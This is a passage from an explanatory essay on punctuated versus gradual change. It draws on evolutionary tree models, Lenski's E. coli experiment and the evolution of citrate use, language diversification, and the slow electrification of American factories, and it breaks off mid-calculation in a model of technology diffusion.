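The model also addresses Futuyma's objection. Suppose a lineage split 80 million years ago and one daughter lineage died out without leaving a fossil. The survivor would still carry the effects of the burst, but the tree would show an unbroken branch. Douglas and colleagues call these hidden splits "stubs" and estimate their number from the rates at which lineages branch, die out and are sampled. A branch with two stubs receives three spikes on average, one for the visible split at its start and one for each hidden split.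 Stubs are more common in the older parts of a tree, where side branches have had more time to die out.

The software compares this model with one that has only gradual change, giving both equal odds at the start. The extra settings in the model with spikes count against it unless they improve the fit. Douglas and colleagues tested the software on gene sequences simulated under a known model. With 500 sites per sequence, it identified the correct model in 150 of 200 cases, and the result was inconclusive in the other 50. It was right in 81 cases with 100 sites and in only 13 with 20 sites, but it did not select the wrong model in any of these trials. When the simulated history included spikes, the gradual model overestimated the total length of the tree by 16%.

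These are good results, but in each simulation change was either purely gradual or partly tied to splits, so they don't show how the software would handle other kinds of uneven change.

Douglas and colleagues then screened 11 standard DNA data sets. Five supported spikes, three counted against them and three were inconclusive. In the five supportive sets, spikes accounted for 9% to 66% of all change. Three more detailed studies all overwhelmingly supported spikes.

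| | Enzymes | Cephalopods | Indo-European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 142 proteins, 494 positions in each | 79 living and fossil animals, 153 traits | 161 languages, 4,990 sets of related words |
| Average spike per split | 0.088 | 0.045 | 0.0012 |
| What one spike changes | About 1 position in 11 | About 7 of the 153 traits | About 6 of the 4,990 word sets |
| Share of all change at splits | 27% | 99% | 24% |

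The enzymes are aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases, which attach amino acids to the molecules that carry them to a growing protein. The family is probably about four billion years old. Some of its splits are gene duplications, which leave a cell with two copies of one gene. One copy can keep doing the old job while the other takes on a new one, much as a parent species can survive alongside its daughter species. Mutation tends to disable a spare copy that does nothing useful, so surviving pairs are likely to be those in which one copy took on a new role. That gives biologists an independent reason to expect bursts here. However, the tree has no dates, so the 27% compares spikes with gradual substitutions and can't show how many years a burst took.

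In the Indo-European tree, gradual change runs at 0.0095 changes per word set per thousand years, so an average spike of 0.0012 equals about 126 years of gradual change. Kaiping and Neureiter (2022), in *Clocks with bursts*, got about 100 years from a related model of four language families. Bursts of that size are small, but together they can account for a quarter of all change in a family that has split many times.

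### Almost all change at the splits?

The cephalopods, a group that includes squid, octopuses and nautiluses, give the most extreme result. Their estimated clock rate is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ changes per trait per million years. For a branch that lasts 100 million years at the average rate, gradual change comes to

2.2 × 10⁻⁵ × 100 = 0.0022 changes per trait

The average spike at a split is 0.045 changes per trait, about 20 times the gradual change expected in 100 million years. Gradual change would need two billion years to equal one spike, and cephalopods have existed for only about 500 million. The clock rate, which measures gradual change, is uncertain, but even the top of its 95% range, 9.2 × 10⁻⁵ changes per trait per million years, gives only 0.0092 changes per trait in 100 million years, a fifth of the average spike.

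Taken literally, this is punctuated equilibrium in an almost pure form. There are several reasons not to take it literally.

The choice of traits affects the result. The data are discrete features, such as the number of fins, which the original researchers compiled to work out how cephalopods are related. A shell can get wider and narrower for millions of years without changing any of these features, so the result is compatible with the many random walks in the fossil surveys. Some of the features also depend on each other. A lineage that loses its shell loses every trait that describes the shell, and the model counts these as separate changes.

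The model also placed a large burst on the nautilus branch. Douglas and colleagues know there was none, because the living nautilus has the same form as its fossil ancestor near the root of the tree. They attribute this false positive to the many hidden splits that the model needed to connect nautiluses with the other cephalopods. A similar error could easily go unnoticed on a branch with a poorer record.

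The model can't date a spike within a branch, because a burst halfway along adds as much change as a burst at the start. It detects that short branches carry nearly as much change as long ones. Bursts at splits would produce this pattern, whereas bursts scattered at random through time would put more change on long branches. But the pattern could also come partly from mistakes in recording a species' traits, which add a similar amount of apparent change to short and long branches, and from dating errors, which could make a branch with ordinary change look too short. The 99% is best read as evidence that cephalopod form changed very unevenly, probably with much of the change near splits.

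In Quanta Magazine's *The Sudden Surges That Forge Evolutionary Trees* (2025), the palaeontologist Gene Hunt said that researchers could probably test the model on hundreds of fossil datasets. Fourteen datasets are too few to show how general the pattern is, and three of the first 11 counted against spikes.

### Body size in mammals

Mark Pagel, who worked on both the 2006 and the 2008 studies, has also argued with colleagues that bursts need no special explanation. Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022), in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, analysed body size in 2,859 species of mammal. Their model detects two kinds of event. In a directional shift, a lineage becomes consistently larger or smaller along one branch. In a change of "evolvability", a group's sizes begin to spread out faster or more slowly, with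 no change in the average.

They found 417 directional shifts and 119 changes in evolvability, and the two rarely occurred together. A typical shift made descendants about five times heavier or lighter than their ancestors. Baleen whales became almost 100 times heavier along a branch of 7.6 million years, and the ancestors of elephant shrews shrank by a factor of more than 100 in 2.25 million years.

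Some of the largest shifts in size lie on the shortest branches, and beyond about ten million years the average shift grows almost no larger with time. If size changed steadily during these shifts, they would be proportionally larger on longer branches. Pagel and colleagues suggest that shifts may happen at or near speciation, after which size stays much the same. Fossil ancestors and descendants, separated by about a tenth as much time as the average branch spans, show a very similar pattern.

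This also suggests another interpretation of the "million-year wait" that Josef Uyeda and colleagues described. The large changes may have happened soon after lineages separated and then persisted.

So far this resembles the cephalopod result. Pagel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the shifts are consistent with Darwinian gradualism, because each one can be the outcome of a biased random walk, in which the steps are no larger than usual but more of them go one way than the other. They checked this by comparing the variation each shift would require with an estimate of what ordinary mutation would have supplied along the same branch, and the estimated supply was generally more than enough.

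The elephant shrews show why. If their ancestors bred once a year, a 130-fold reduction over 2.25 million years requires an average change of about 0.0002% per generation. If the whole reduction happened in the first 1% of the branch, the average rises to about 0.02%, still far too little to notice from one generation to the next.

Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from two meanings of "gradual". Douglas and colleagues reject a steady rate of change, while Pagel and colleagues defend small steps, so both can be right. Douglas and colleagues do use stronger language, writing of an "inability of gradualism" to explain important processes and comparing a burst to a repulsion that drives lineages apart. But their spike is an amount of change with no specified mechanism, and they call it instantaneous only relative to very long branches. The causes they propose, such as moving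 into a new habitat or finding a use for a spare gene, are ordinary. Pagel told Quanta Magazine that the new study adds to the support for punctuated equilibrium, and explained the bursts as very rapid adaptation.

Douglas and colleagues assign a spike to every split, but the mammal tree of 2,859 species has more than 5,000 branches and only 417 shifts, so over 90% of its branches had no detectable directional change in size. Either most splits in mammals bring little change, or they change traits other than size. A study of many traits in the same mammals could show which. On present evidence, rapid change often comes with branching but is probably not a regular result of it.

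### What the language trees show about culture

Atkinson and colleagues open with Noah Webster, who wanted the newly independent United States to have its own system of language as well as its own government. Webster's dictionary is an example of schismogenesis, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's term for the way groups exaggerate their differences. If schismogenesis causes the bursts of language change, people who break away from a community change their speech partly to sound different.

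Atkinson and colleagues also considered a founder effect. A small group that leaves a larger one takes only some of the larger group's words, so its vocabulary unintentionally differs from the start. The high figure for Polynesian fits this explanation, but island settlers might also have wanted to set themselves apart.

The contrast between vocabulary and grammar can't show whether founder effects or a desire to sound different caused the bursts, though Greenhill and colleagues thought it might help. Both explanations predict larger bursts in vocabulary. Even a small group of settlers knows the whole grammar of their language, so a founder effect should hardly change it, but they might forget rare words. People who want to sound different would also start with words, because speakers notice them more than grammar. The words in these studies are some evidence against simple forgetting, because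 no group of settlers forgets its words for "hand" and "leg". But a small group might still settle by chance on one of two common words for the same thing.

Padilla-Iglesias, Gjesfjeld and Vinicius (2020), in *Geographical and social isolation drive the evolution of Austronesian languages*, compared 50 languages and found that larger communities create new words faster. This fits poorly with the idea that small groups are the main source of change. But they measured change over the whole life of a language, so they could have missed a founder effect, which would last only a short time after the split.

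Rapid change could also lead to splitting, rather than the reverse, as it could for genes. Two dialects count as separate languages once they differ enough, so a community whose speech changes quickly will seem to have split more often. Roberts, Widmer and Mansfield (2025), in *Punctuated Evolution and the Social Dynamics of Language Diversification*, have begun to test the social explanation. They use the model of Douglas and colleagues to estimate the burst on each branch, then test whether bursts are larger where neighbouring groups have more contact, since people who live side by side have more reason to mark their differences than people on distant islands. Their results are preliminary, and they list founder effects, outside contact and bias in the method as alternative explanations.

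Languages also lack the stasis that the 1972 theory describes. If 24% of change in Indo-European vocabulary happens at splits, the other 76% happens between them, as words go out of use in communities that are not dividing. The same is true of the enzymes and DNA. These cases support a link between branching and faster change, but not the claim that lineages otherwise stay much the same.

The result also does not automatically extend from basic vocabulary to culture in general. Linguists choose these words because speakers rarely borrow them from other languages, so they form a fairly clean tree. People often copy tools, laws and ways of organising work from strangers, and this mixing makes a tree of cornets or programming languages much harder to interpret.

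## Bacteria in a flask: unseen mutations and a sudden new ability

Fossils and family trees preserve only part of what happened, so biologists can rarely measure whether something built up before a sudden change. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* makes this possible. It began on 24 February 1988, according to Michigan State University's timeline, and is still running.

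Lenski started 12 identical populations in flasks of broth containing a little glucose. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold. That takes about 6.64 doublings, so each population goes through roughly 2,400 generations a year. Every 75 days, or about 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample. The frozen cells stay alive, so they can thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants.

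The temperature and the broth recipe never change. No bacteria arrive from outside and the strain cannot swap genes, so all new variation comes from mutation.

### Steps in cell size

In 1996 Santiago Elena, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski published measurements of average cell size in one population over 3,000 generations. According to Scientific American's *Score One for Punk Eek*, they took a sample every 15 days. The average size hardly changed for the first few hundred generations, then shot up by almost 30%. It levelled off, surged again and then stayed level for the rest of the study.

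Elena and colleagues explained the steps by rare beneficial mutations, each of which swept through the whole population. If carriers of a mutation reproduce faster than other cells by a fraction s, their share p of the population changes at the rate

dp/dt = s × p × (1 − p)

The rate is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1 and highest when carriers make up half the population. With an advantage of 10%, carriers need about 92 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, and the samples were about 100 generations apart. If the carriers were also larger, average size would have jumped from one sample to the next.

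The steps were not an artefact of sampling, because each one occurred when one type of cell replaced another. Critics told Scientific American that the steps appeared only because the researchers had sampled so often. They were probably right that less frequent sampling would have shown a more gradual rise.

A better objection is that the experiment does not show punctuated equilibrium. The summary in *Science*, which Rylander (1996) posted as *Microbes Hint at a Mechanism Behind Punctuated Evolution*, said that a single asexual population might reveal little about how species arise. Niles Eldredge similarly said that the theory was meant for multicellular animals that reproduce sexually. The steps in cell size also required no branching or isolation, since the larger cells displaced the smaller ones in the same flask. The experiment produced a punctuated pattern through ordinary natural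 selection in an unchanging environment.

### Waiting at a saddle point

In *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit*, Bakhtin, Katsnelson and colleagues (2021) worked out when a population should behave this way. They used a fitness landscape, a map from each possible genotype to how well it performs, on which evolution tends to move uphill. They argue that a well-adapted population is more likely to be near a saddle point than at the top of a peak, where biologists usually picture it. A saddle point resembles a mountain pass, in that the ground falls away in most directions but still rises in at least one. A genome can change in millions of ways, and it is unlikely that every one would reduce fitness.

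In their model, the population has a constant size N. From its present genotype, k beneficial mutations are within reach, and each arises at a rate λ per individual. Two times then govern the pattern:

time until a beneficial mutation appears ≈ 1/(kλN)

time for it to take over ≈ (ln N)/s

Suppose N is 10 million and the only available beneficial mutation arises once in every 100 billion reproductions. It takes 10,000 generations on average to appear. If its advantage is 5%, it then takes over in about 16.1/0.05, or 322, generations. The wait therefore makes up about 97% of the total time. Real waits are longer, because many beneficial mutants die out by chance while they are still few.

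In a population 100 times larger, the takeover slows only slightly, to 414 generations, because its length depends on the logarithm of N. But the wait shrinks to 100 generations, so several new beneficial mutants appear during each takeover and compete with one another, and the quiet periods disappear. The model therefore requires both a large population and beneficial mutations so rare that the next one seldom arrives before the last has finished spreading.

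Bakhtin and colleagues think that most natural populations meet this condition, because harmful mutations vastly outnumber beneficial ones in well-adapted organisms. For an animal population of about 100,000, they calculate that the pattern requires fewer than about 1,000 available beneficial mutations, which they consider realistic. This estimate is plausible, but nobody has counted the beneficial mutations available to a wild species. They also list exceptions, including advanced cancers, blooms of microbes and populations whose environment has just changed.

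Their preprint was titled *Punctuated equilibrium as the default mode of evolution of large populations*. In the abstract of the published version, they write more cautiously that evolution "seems to closely resemble" punctuated equilibrium. The caution is justified, because in the model a new type completely replaces the old one and no lineage splits.

In this model, nothing builds up unseen during the wait, because the chance of a beneficial mutation is the same in every generation. Stasis in the 1972 theory also involves no hidden buildup.

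### Smooth curves from the same flasks

Other measurements from Lenski's experiment show no steps. All 12 populations became much fitter, quickly at first and then more slowly, but improvement never stopped, as Blount (2017) recounts in *Replaying Evolution*. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues found that average fitness follows a power law. If w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations, then

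w = (1 + bt)ᵃ

where a and b are constants estimated from the data. Once t is large, each doubling of the elapsed time multiplies fitness by about 2ᵃ. With an exponent of 0.1, for example, that is a gain of about 7%, whether the doubling takes 5,000 generations or 25,000. The curve keeps flattening but has no ceiling.

Average fitness can rise smoothly even when the underlying changes come in steps. Fitness reflects every beneficial mutation, including the many that don't alter cell size, and averaging over 12 populations blurs sweeps that happen at different times. Sweeps within a population can also overlap.

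The saddle-point model accounts for some of the slowing. If ten beneficial mutations are available and each works independently, the wait for the last is ten times as long as the wait for the first, because only one remains to be found. But the model's population eventually reaches a local peak and stops improving, whereas the power law continues to rise. Some mutations can make further beneficial mutations possible, which may be why the bacteria have not run out.

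Mutations have also continued to accumulate. Benjamin Good and colleagues followed them through 60,000 generations and reported in 2017 that the populations' DNA was still evolving. The project's website, The LTEE, lists a 2022 statistical test that detected positive selection in genetic data covering 62,750 generations, so at least some of the later mutations were beneficial.

Change over the first 3,000 generations would look punctuated to a biologist who measured only cell size but smooth to one who measured only average fitness.

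### A food the bacteria could not eat

Besides glucose, the broth has always contained a second possible food, citrate, the acid that makes orange juice tart. Its concentration is about 12 times that of glucose. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* traces the recipe to 1950, when microbiologists found that extra citrate made penicillin deadlier in a procedure for isolating mutants. Later laboratories kept the recipe, although *E. coli* needs less than a hundredth as much citrate to help it take up iron.

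*E. coli* can digest citrate but cannot bring it into the cell when oxygen is present. This inability helps define the species, and microbiologists reported only one exception in the 20th century.

In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, researcher Tim Cooper noticed that one of the 12 flasks was much cloudier than the rest. The bacteria in it were growing on citrate. Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced 29 samples from this population's history and divided the change into three stages (*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, 2012).

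1. **Potentiation.** Earlier mutations produced a genetic background in which the new ability was within reach of one further mutation.
2. **Actualization.** By generation 31,500, a mutation had produced cells that could grow on citrate, though extremely weakly.
3. **Refinement.** Further mutations strengthened the ability until citrate users dominated the population.

The decisive mutation gave an existing gene a new switch. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but its usual switch keeps it off when oxygen is present. A nearby gene, *rnk*, has a switch that works in oxygen. At about generation 31,000, a cell duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters, leaving two copies end to end. Where the copies met, the *rnk* switch from one sat in front of *citT* in the other, so the cell began to make the citrate-carrying protein in oxygen.

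To test this explanation, Blount and colleagues put the *rnk* switch in front of *citT* in cells that had not evolved the ability. The engineered cells could use citrate, but they began to grow on it only after more than 60 hours without glucose, and each flask in the experiment lasts 24 hours. Even so, they had a 1% advantage over their parent strain under the experiment's usual conditions, enough for selection to act on.

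Later cells carried more copies of the new arrangement, as many as nine in one case. When Blount and colleagues gave a prepared cell many copies at once, it grew about as well on citrate as cells from generation 33,000. Extra copies could explain the sudden population growth that clouded the flask, which came at least 1,500 generations, or more than seven months, after the ability first appeared.

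The refinement of citrate use is still incomplete. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes citrate-using bacteria whose descendants spent 2,500 generations with citrate as their only food. The descendants adapted quickly, but many cells still died, which suggests that the rest of their physiology is poorly suited to this diet.

### Replaying the experiment

Chance could explain both the long delay and why only one of the 12 populations succeeded. If the duplication was extremely rare but needed no earlier mutations, it could have happened in any population at any time. The ancestor's rate of mutation to citrate use was too low to measure, but it was at most 3.6 in 10 trillion per cell per generation. A flask produces about 300 million new cells a day, so at that rate it would produce at most one such mutant every 25 years on average.

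Zachary Blount tested whether the ability depended on earlier mutations or only on a lucky mutation that could have happened at any time. He thawed bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If no earlier mutations were needed, bacteria from early and late generations should have evolved the ability equally often. Over almost three years he tested more than 40 trillion cells, from 270 starting clones. Citrate use evolved again 17 times, always in bacteria descended from generation 20,000 or later.

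The population's family tree strengthens the evidence for preparatory mutations. At least three lineages had coexisted in the flask for more than 10,000 generations before citrate use appeared. In the lineage where it first evolved, 8 of the 37 clones that Blount and colleagues could place on the tree produced citrate users again, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two lineages. They inferred at least two preparatory mutations, one from before the lineages separated and one found only in the lineage that first evolved citrate use.

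The earlier mutations could have prepared the cells by making the duplication more likely, or by making the transporter more useful once it was switched on. Blount and colleagues tested this by giving many copies of the new arrangement to the ancestor and to a member of each lineage. All four could then use citrate, but only the cell from the successful lineage grew well and consistently. The replays had also reached the same result through different mutations. In some, *citT* was duplicated with different boundaries, and in others a mobile piece of DNA was inserted and switched the gene on. Both results indicate that the earlier mutations prepared the cell mainly by changing its metabolism, although some may also have made its DNA easier to rearrange.

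Blount traces much of this preparation to another food, acetate, the acid in vinegar. Early in the experiment, some cells began to eat glucose faster but leaked acetate. Other cells specialised in eating the acetate, and mutations improved the metabolic cycle that processes both acetate and citrate. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* links the preparation and the later improvement to changes in the activity of one enzyme in this cycle. Some of the other 11 populations had one or two of the acetate mutations, but none had all three that Blount considers important. Without the last of them, the ability to take in citrate harmed the cell.

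This case fully fits the idea of hidden accumulation. The cells still could not use citrate, but their chance of evolving that ability rose, and the replays measured that chance separately at different dates. Selection favoured the acetate mutations because they helped cells eat acetate. The mutations also turned out to be useful for citrate use, but no pressure towards it was building up. The other 11 populations lived in the same broth for just as long, and by 2017, after 66,500 generations, none of them had evolved the ability.

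The change in citrate use looks more like branching than the steps in cell size do, because cells without the new ability survived alongside those that had it. But it still doesn't fit the 1972 theory. The main lineages had separated more than 10,000 generations earlier without a visible burst of change, and no population was isolated at the edge of a range. The new ability came from a mutation within one of these lineages.

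### Did it have to take 15 years?

In 2016, D. J. Van Hofwegen, C. J. Hovde and S. A. Minnich showed that *E. coli* can evolve citrate use quickly if it has long periods to grow on citrate. Roth and Maisnier-Patin, in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, suggested that the 15-year delay might therefore result from intermittent selection, since the daily transfer keeps interrupting growth on citrate. If so, the population's particular history is less needed to explain the delay.

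The 60-hour lag in Blount and colleagues' engineered cells supports part of this criticism. A weak citrate user left in the same flask for weeks has time to multiply, but one transferred to fresh glucose every day has little chance to use its new ability. Blount answered that fast evolution of the trait usually requires long, intense selection unlike what *E. coli* normally encounters in nature or the laboratory.

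The two findings are compatible. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that the delay depends on the conditions, so the figure of 31,000 generations doesn't measure how hard it is to evolve citrate use. But quick evolution under other conditions can't explain why late clones succeeded in the replays when early ones failed, or why the same DNA worked much better in one lineage than in the others. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor also reports a dispute about whether the rapid mutants contained "new genetic information", and judges it more semantic than scientific.

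Competition probably also lengthened the delay. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* argues that the population had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition subsided. A mutation with a 1% benefit is easily lost while others with benefits of 5% or 10% are spreading. The length of the delay therefore depended on the daily transfers and rival mutations as well as on preparation.

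*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that mutations often depended on earlier ones in a separate experiment too. Many were beneficial only to bacteria that had already acquired certain others.

### Change that makes no visible difference

The acetate mutations had effects of their own, but mutations with no visible effect can also prepare bacteria for a new ability. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* (Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues, 2018) explains this with neutral networks. A neutral network is the set of all genotypes that produce the same trait. Each genotype is a point, and a line joins any two that differ by a single mutation.

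RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, is the standard example. An RNA molecule folds into a shape that depends on its sequence, but there are far more sequences than shapes, so an enormous number of sequences can share one shape. A population can drift from one of these sequences to another while natural selection preserves the shape. After many steps, the sequence may be almost entirely different, and a single mutation may now produce a shape that one mutation could not have produced from the original sequence. If that shape is fitter, it spreads quickly.

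Blount describes a natural case, the receptor that lets humans and other bony vertebrates respond to the hormone cortisol. Biologists led by Joseph Thornton reconstructed its ancestors from the sequences of living relatives. Between about 440 and 420 million years ago, five mutations changed a receptor that responded to several hormones into one that responded only to cortisol. But when they put those five mutations into the older receptor, it stopped responding to any hormone. To respond only to cortisol, it also needed two other mutations from the same period, which by themselves had no effect on which hormones it detected. A third such mutation, from before 440 million years ago, was also necessary. The biologists inferred the ancestral proteins, so this evidence is less direct than evidence from frozen bacteria, but they could test in the laboratory what each mutation did.

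Influenza provides evidence from living populations. Aguirre and colleagues cite studies in which the genetic diversity of influenza A grew before the appearance of a strain that could escape people's existing immunity. Researchers can measure that diversity before such a strain appears, which is necessary to test for hidden accumulation.

However, neutral drift has no direction, so it can bring a population next to a useful new trait or carry it away again. A longer quiet period therefore does not always make a jump more likely. Bakhtin and colleagues include this drift in their model, where populations wander through neutral networks while they wait near a saddle point. They assume that all genotypes in a network have about the same access to beneficial mutations, so waiting brings their populations no closer to a jump. In the citrate flask, lineages that looked alike differed greatly in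 their access to beneficial mutations.

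## Electric motors in factories: slow adoption, then a fast change

In the 1980s American firms bought computers in large numbers, yet productivity grew more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). He argued that factories, too, had gained little from electricity for about four decades. In 1899 electric motors supplied about a twentieth of the power that drove American factory machinery. By 1919 they supplied more than half, and in the 1920s manufacturing productivity grew several times faster than before.

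### Why a new engine changed so little

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove every machine. Steel or iron shafts ran the length of each floor's ceiling, and leather belts connected them to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the consequences. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work required a different order. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. The holes for belts between floors let fire spread.

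Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Most early users replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but work on the factory floor went on as before.

In the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines. They could stop one group while the others ran, and they typically saved 20% to 25% of their coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs. Even where it was 3%, using a quarter less cut total costs by only 0.75%, so a manufacturer with a working steam engine had little reason to scrap it.

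### A motor for every machine

The bigger gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. Without shafts overhead, they could install travelling cranes and better lighting, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. A motor failure stopped only one machine. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites a 1934 estimate that moving materials took more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill. Shorter routes could therefore save much more than cheaper fuel.

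In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that powering factories with electric motors often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts, whose results may not have been typical.

Unit drive also had a serious drawback, because it often required five to seven times as much total motor capacity as group drive. The machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so a shared motor could be sized for their average load, but with unit drive each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand. In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines, and group drive still had defenders in 1926.

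### What built up during the delay

Electricity became much cheaper. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that its real price fell by 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, by 6.8% a year over the next decade and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Utilities were merging small systems and installing steam turbines, and larger turbines cost less per unit of power. The share of factory motor capacity run on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919. Small firms that could not have afforded a power plant could now use motors too.

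The machines also had to change. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models for unit drive, but the engineer F. B. Duncan complained that machine tools needed a complete redesign around the motor. Manufacturers also needed expertise, and from 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent them motors and supplied engineers to install the motors at no charge.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to the cost of replacing factories that still worked. Those factories were ageing, and when investment picked up in the 1920s, firms could build new ones around unit drive.

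Damron's records of individual factories in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 support parts of this account. Steam-powered factories were more likely to electrify than water-powered ones, whose owners had more to lose by abandoning their existing equipment. Corporations electrified more readily than partnerships or individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made electrification more likely, but only within about 30 kilometres.

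Electrification therefore involved hidden accumulation, as the price of power fell and toolmakers changed their designs while most factories still ran on steam. Historians can trace much of this accumulation without inferring it from the later boom. Some of these preparations were deliberate, unlike the acetate mutations in Lenski's bacteria, because utilities and toolmakers wanted factories to switch.

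### How much of the 1920s boom came from electricity?

David and Wright measure productivity as manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, and industries that electrified more tended to use their capital more productively. Both findings fit the idea that factories saved on shafts and buildings and moved materials through faster.

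Changes in the labour market also affected all these industries. More than a million Europeans a year had come to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war and then new laws ended this mass immigration, and after 1920 real hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers had more reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. David and Wright think the boom came from electrification and these labour market changes together.

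Manufacturing productivity rose by about 76% over the decade. If every factory had switched to electric drive during those ten years and become 30% more productive, electricity would explain just under half of that growth by a rough calculation that allows for compounding. Damron reports that earlier studies, including David's, attributed between a quarter and a half of the growth to electricity. For the upper estimate to hold, nearly every factory would need to have done as well as the successful ones in Crocker's reports, but many had already installed motors before 1919.

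Nobody counted how many factories used unit drive. Devine uses engineering debates, machine tool design and the growth of utilities to infer that it became common after the First World War. The claim that rearranging factories caused the boom is plausible, but the evidence for when factories were rearranged is indirect.

Later research has made the change look less sudden. In *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002), Ristuccia and Solomou separated the long-term trend in American labour productivity from the business cycle. They found that trend growth sped up between 1906 and 1924 and then stayed at the higher rate, so part of the 1920s boom was cyclical. They found no such acceleration in Germany. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (2014), they compared five countries and found no general boost to productivity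 from the spread of electric power.

The delay may also have been mostly a wait for cheap power. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compared energy-intensive industries with industries that used little energy, both in counties within 70 kilometres of early hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. Near the plants, labour productivity in the energy-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900. Manufacturers there also changed their use of machinery and their mix of workers within ten years of getting electricity. When the paper compared industries without regard to location, it found the familiar long delay.

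This is good evidence that factories did not need decades to learn how to use electricity. It does not rule out a national boom in the 1920s, because cheap power reached most of the country late.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, dispute electricity's importance for the wider economy. They estimate that four groups of "great inventions", including electricity, produced just under 40% of American productivity growth from 1899 to 1941. Their contribution rose steadily, from about 0.3 percentage points a year in the first decade to just over 0.8 in the 1930s. Bakker and colleagues also reject David's argument that electricity raised productivity indirectly, through spillovers between industries.

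Electricity was probably a major cause of the manufacturing boom, but there is little evidence that it accounted for most of the boom.

### Why an S-shaped curve is not a jump

The use of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve: it grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The simplest version is the equation that described a beneficial mutation spreading through a flask:

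dp/dt = r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of users and r sets the speed. If people learn about a technology from its users, adoption starts slowly because there are few users to learn from. Differences between firms can also produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose each factory switches when electricity becomes cheap enough for it, and most factories have costs close to the average. As the price falls steadily, a few factories will switch early, many in the middle and a few late.

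The table compares motors' share of factory horsepower with a curve in which r is 0.14 and the share reaches 50% in 1917. The motors' shares are calculated from census figures that Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing*.

| Year | Motors' share | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| 1904 | 11.6% | 13.9% |
| 1909 | 25.4% | 24.6% |
| 1914 | 38.9% | 39.7% |
| 1919 | 55.0% | 57.0% |
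| 1925 | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| 1929 | 82.3% | 84.3% |

The curve stays within three percentage points of the census figures throughout, even though r is constant. Between 1904 and 1925 the actual share grew by 2.7 to 3.2 points a year in every interval, so on this measure there was no sudden takeoff after the First World War.

Every S-shaped curve has a fast middle section, so that feature can't by itself show a punctuated pattern. A sharp rise in the growth rate r would be better evidence, as would a period of change that was very short compared with the quiet periods around it. On the fitted curve, adoption takes about 31 years to go from 10% to 90%. That is short compared with the long use of shafts and belts, but it would hardly have seemed sudden to someone running a factory.

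Horsepower is also an imperfect measure, because a factory that replaced one group motor with many separate motors could install several times as much capacity without producing more. Some of the later growth in the motors' share therefore reflects the move from group drive to unit drive.

Change in a single factory could be much more abrupt than in the national figures. A firm that opened a new plant with unit drive changed its whole layout at once. The national curve is smooth because it combines thousands of such changes made in different years. Similarly, average fitness rose smoothly across Lenski's flasks because mutations swept through them at different times.

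### When steady improvement does cause a jump

In *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion* (1999), Christoph Loch and Bernardo Huberman described a process that can produce a real jump. In their model, an old and a new technology both improve steadily. Users repeatedly choose between them but can't judge performance exactly, and each technology works better when more people use it. This creates two stable states, one with the old technology as the standard and one with the new.

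A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose the old technology is worth 10 points to a firm and improves by 0.1 points a year, while the new one starts at 6 and improves by 0.5. Each is worth up to 4 points more, in proportion to the share of firms using it. If p is the share using the new technology, its advantage in year t is

(6 + 0.5t + 4p) − (10 + 0.1t + 4(1 − p)) = 0.4t + 8p − 8

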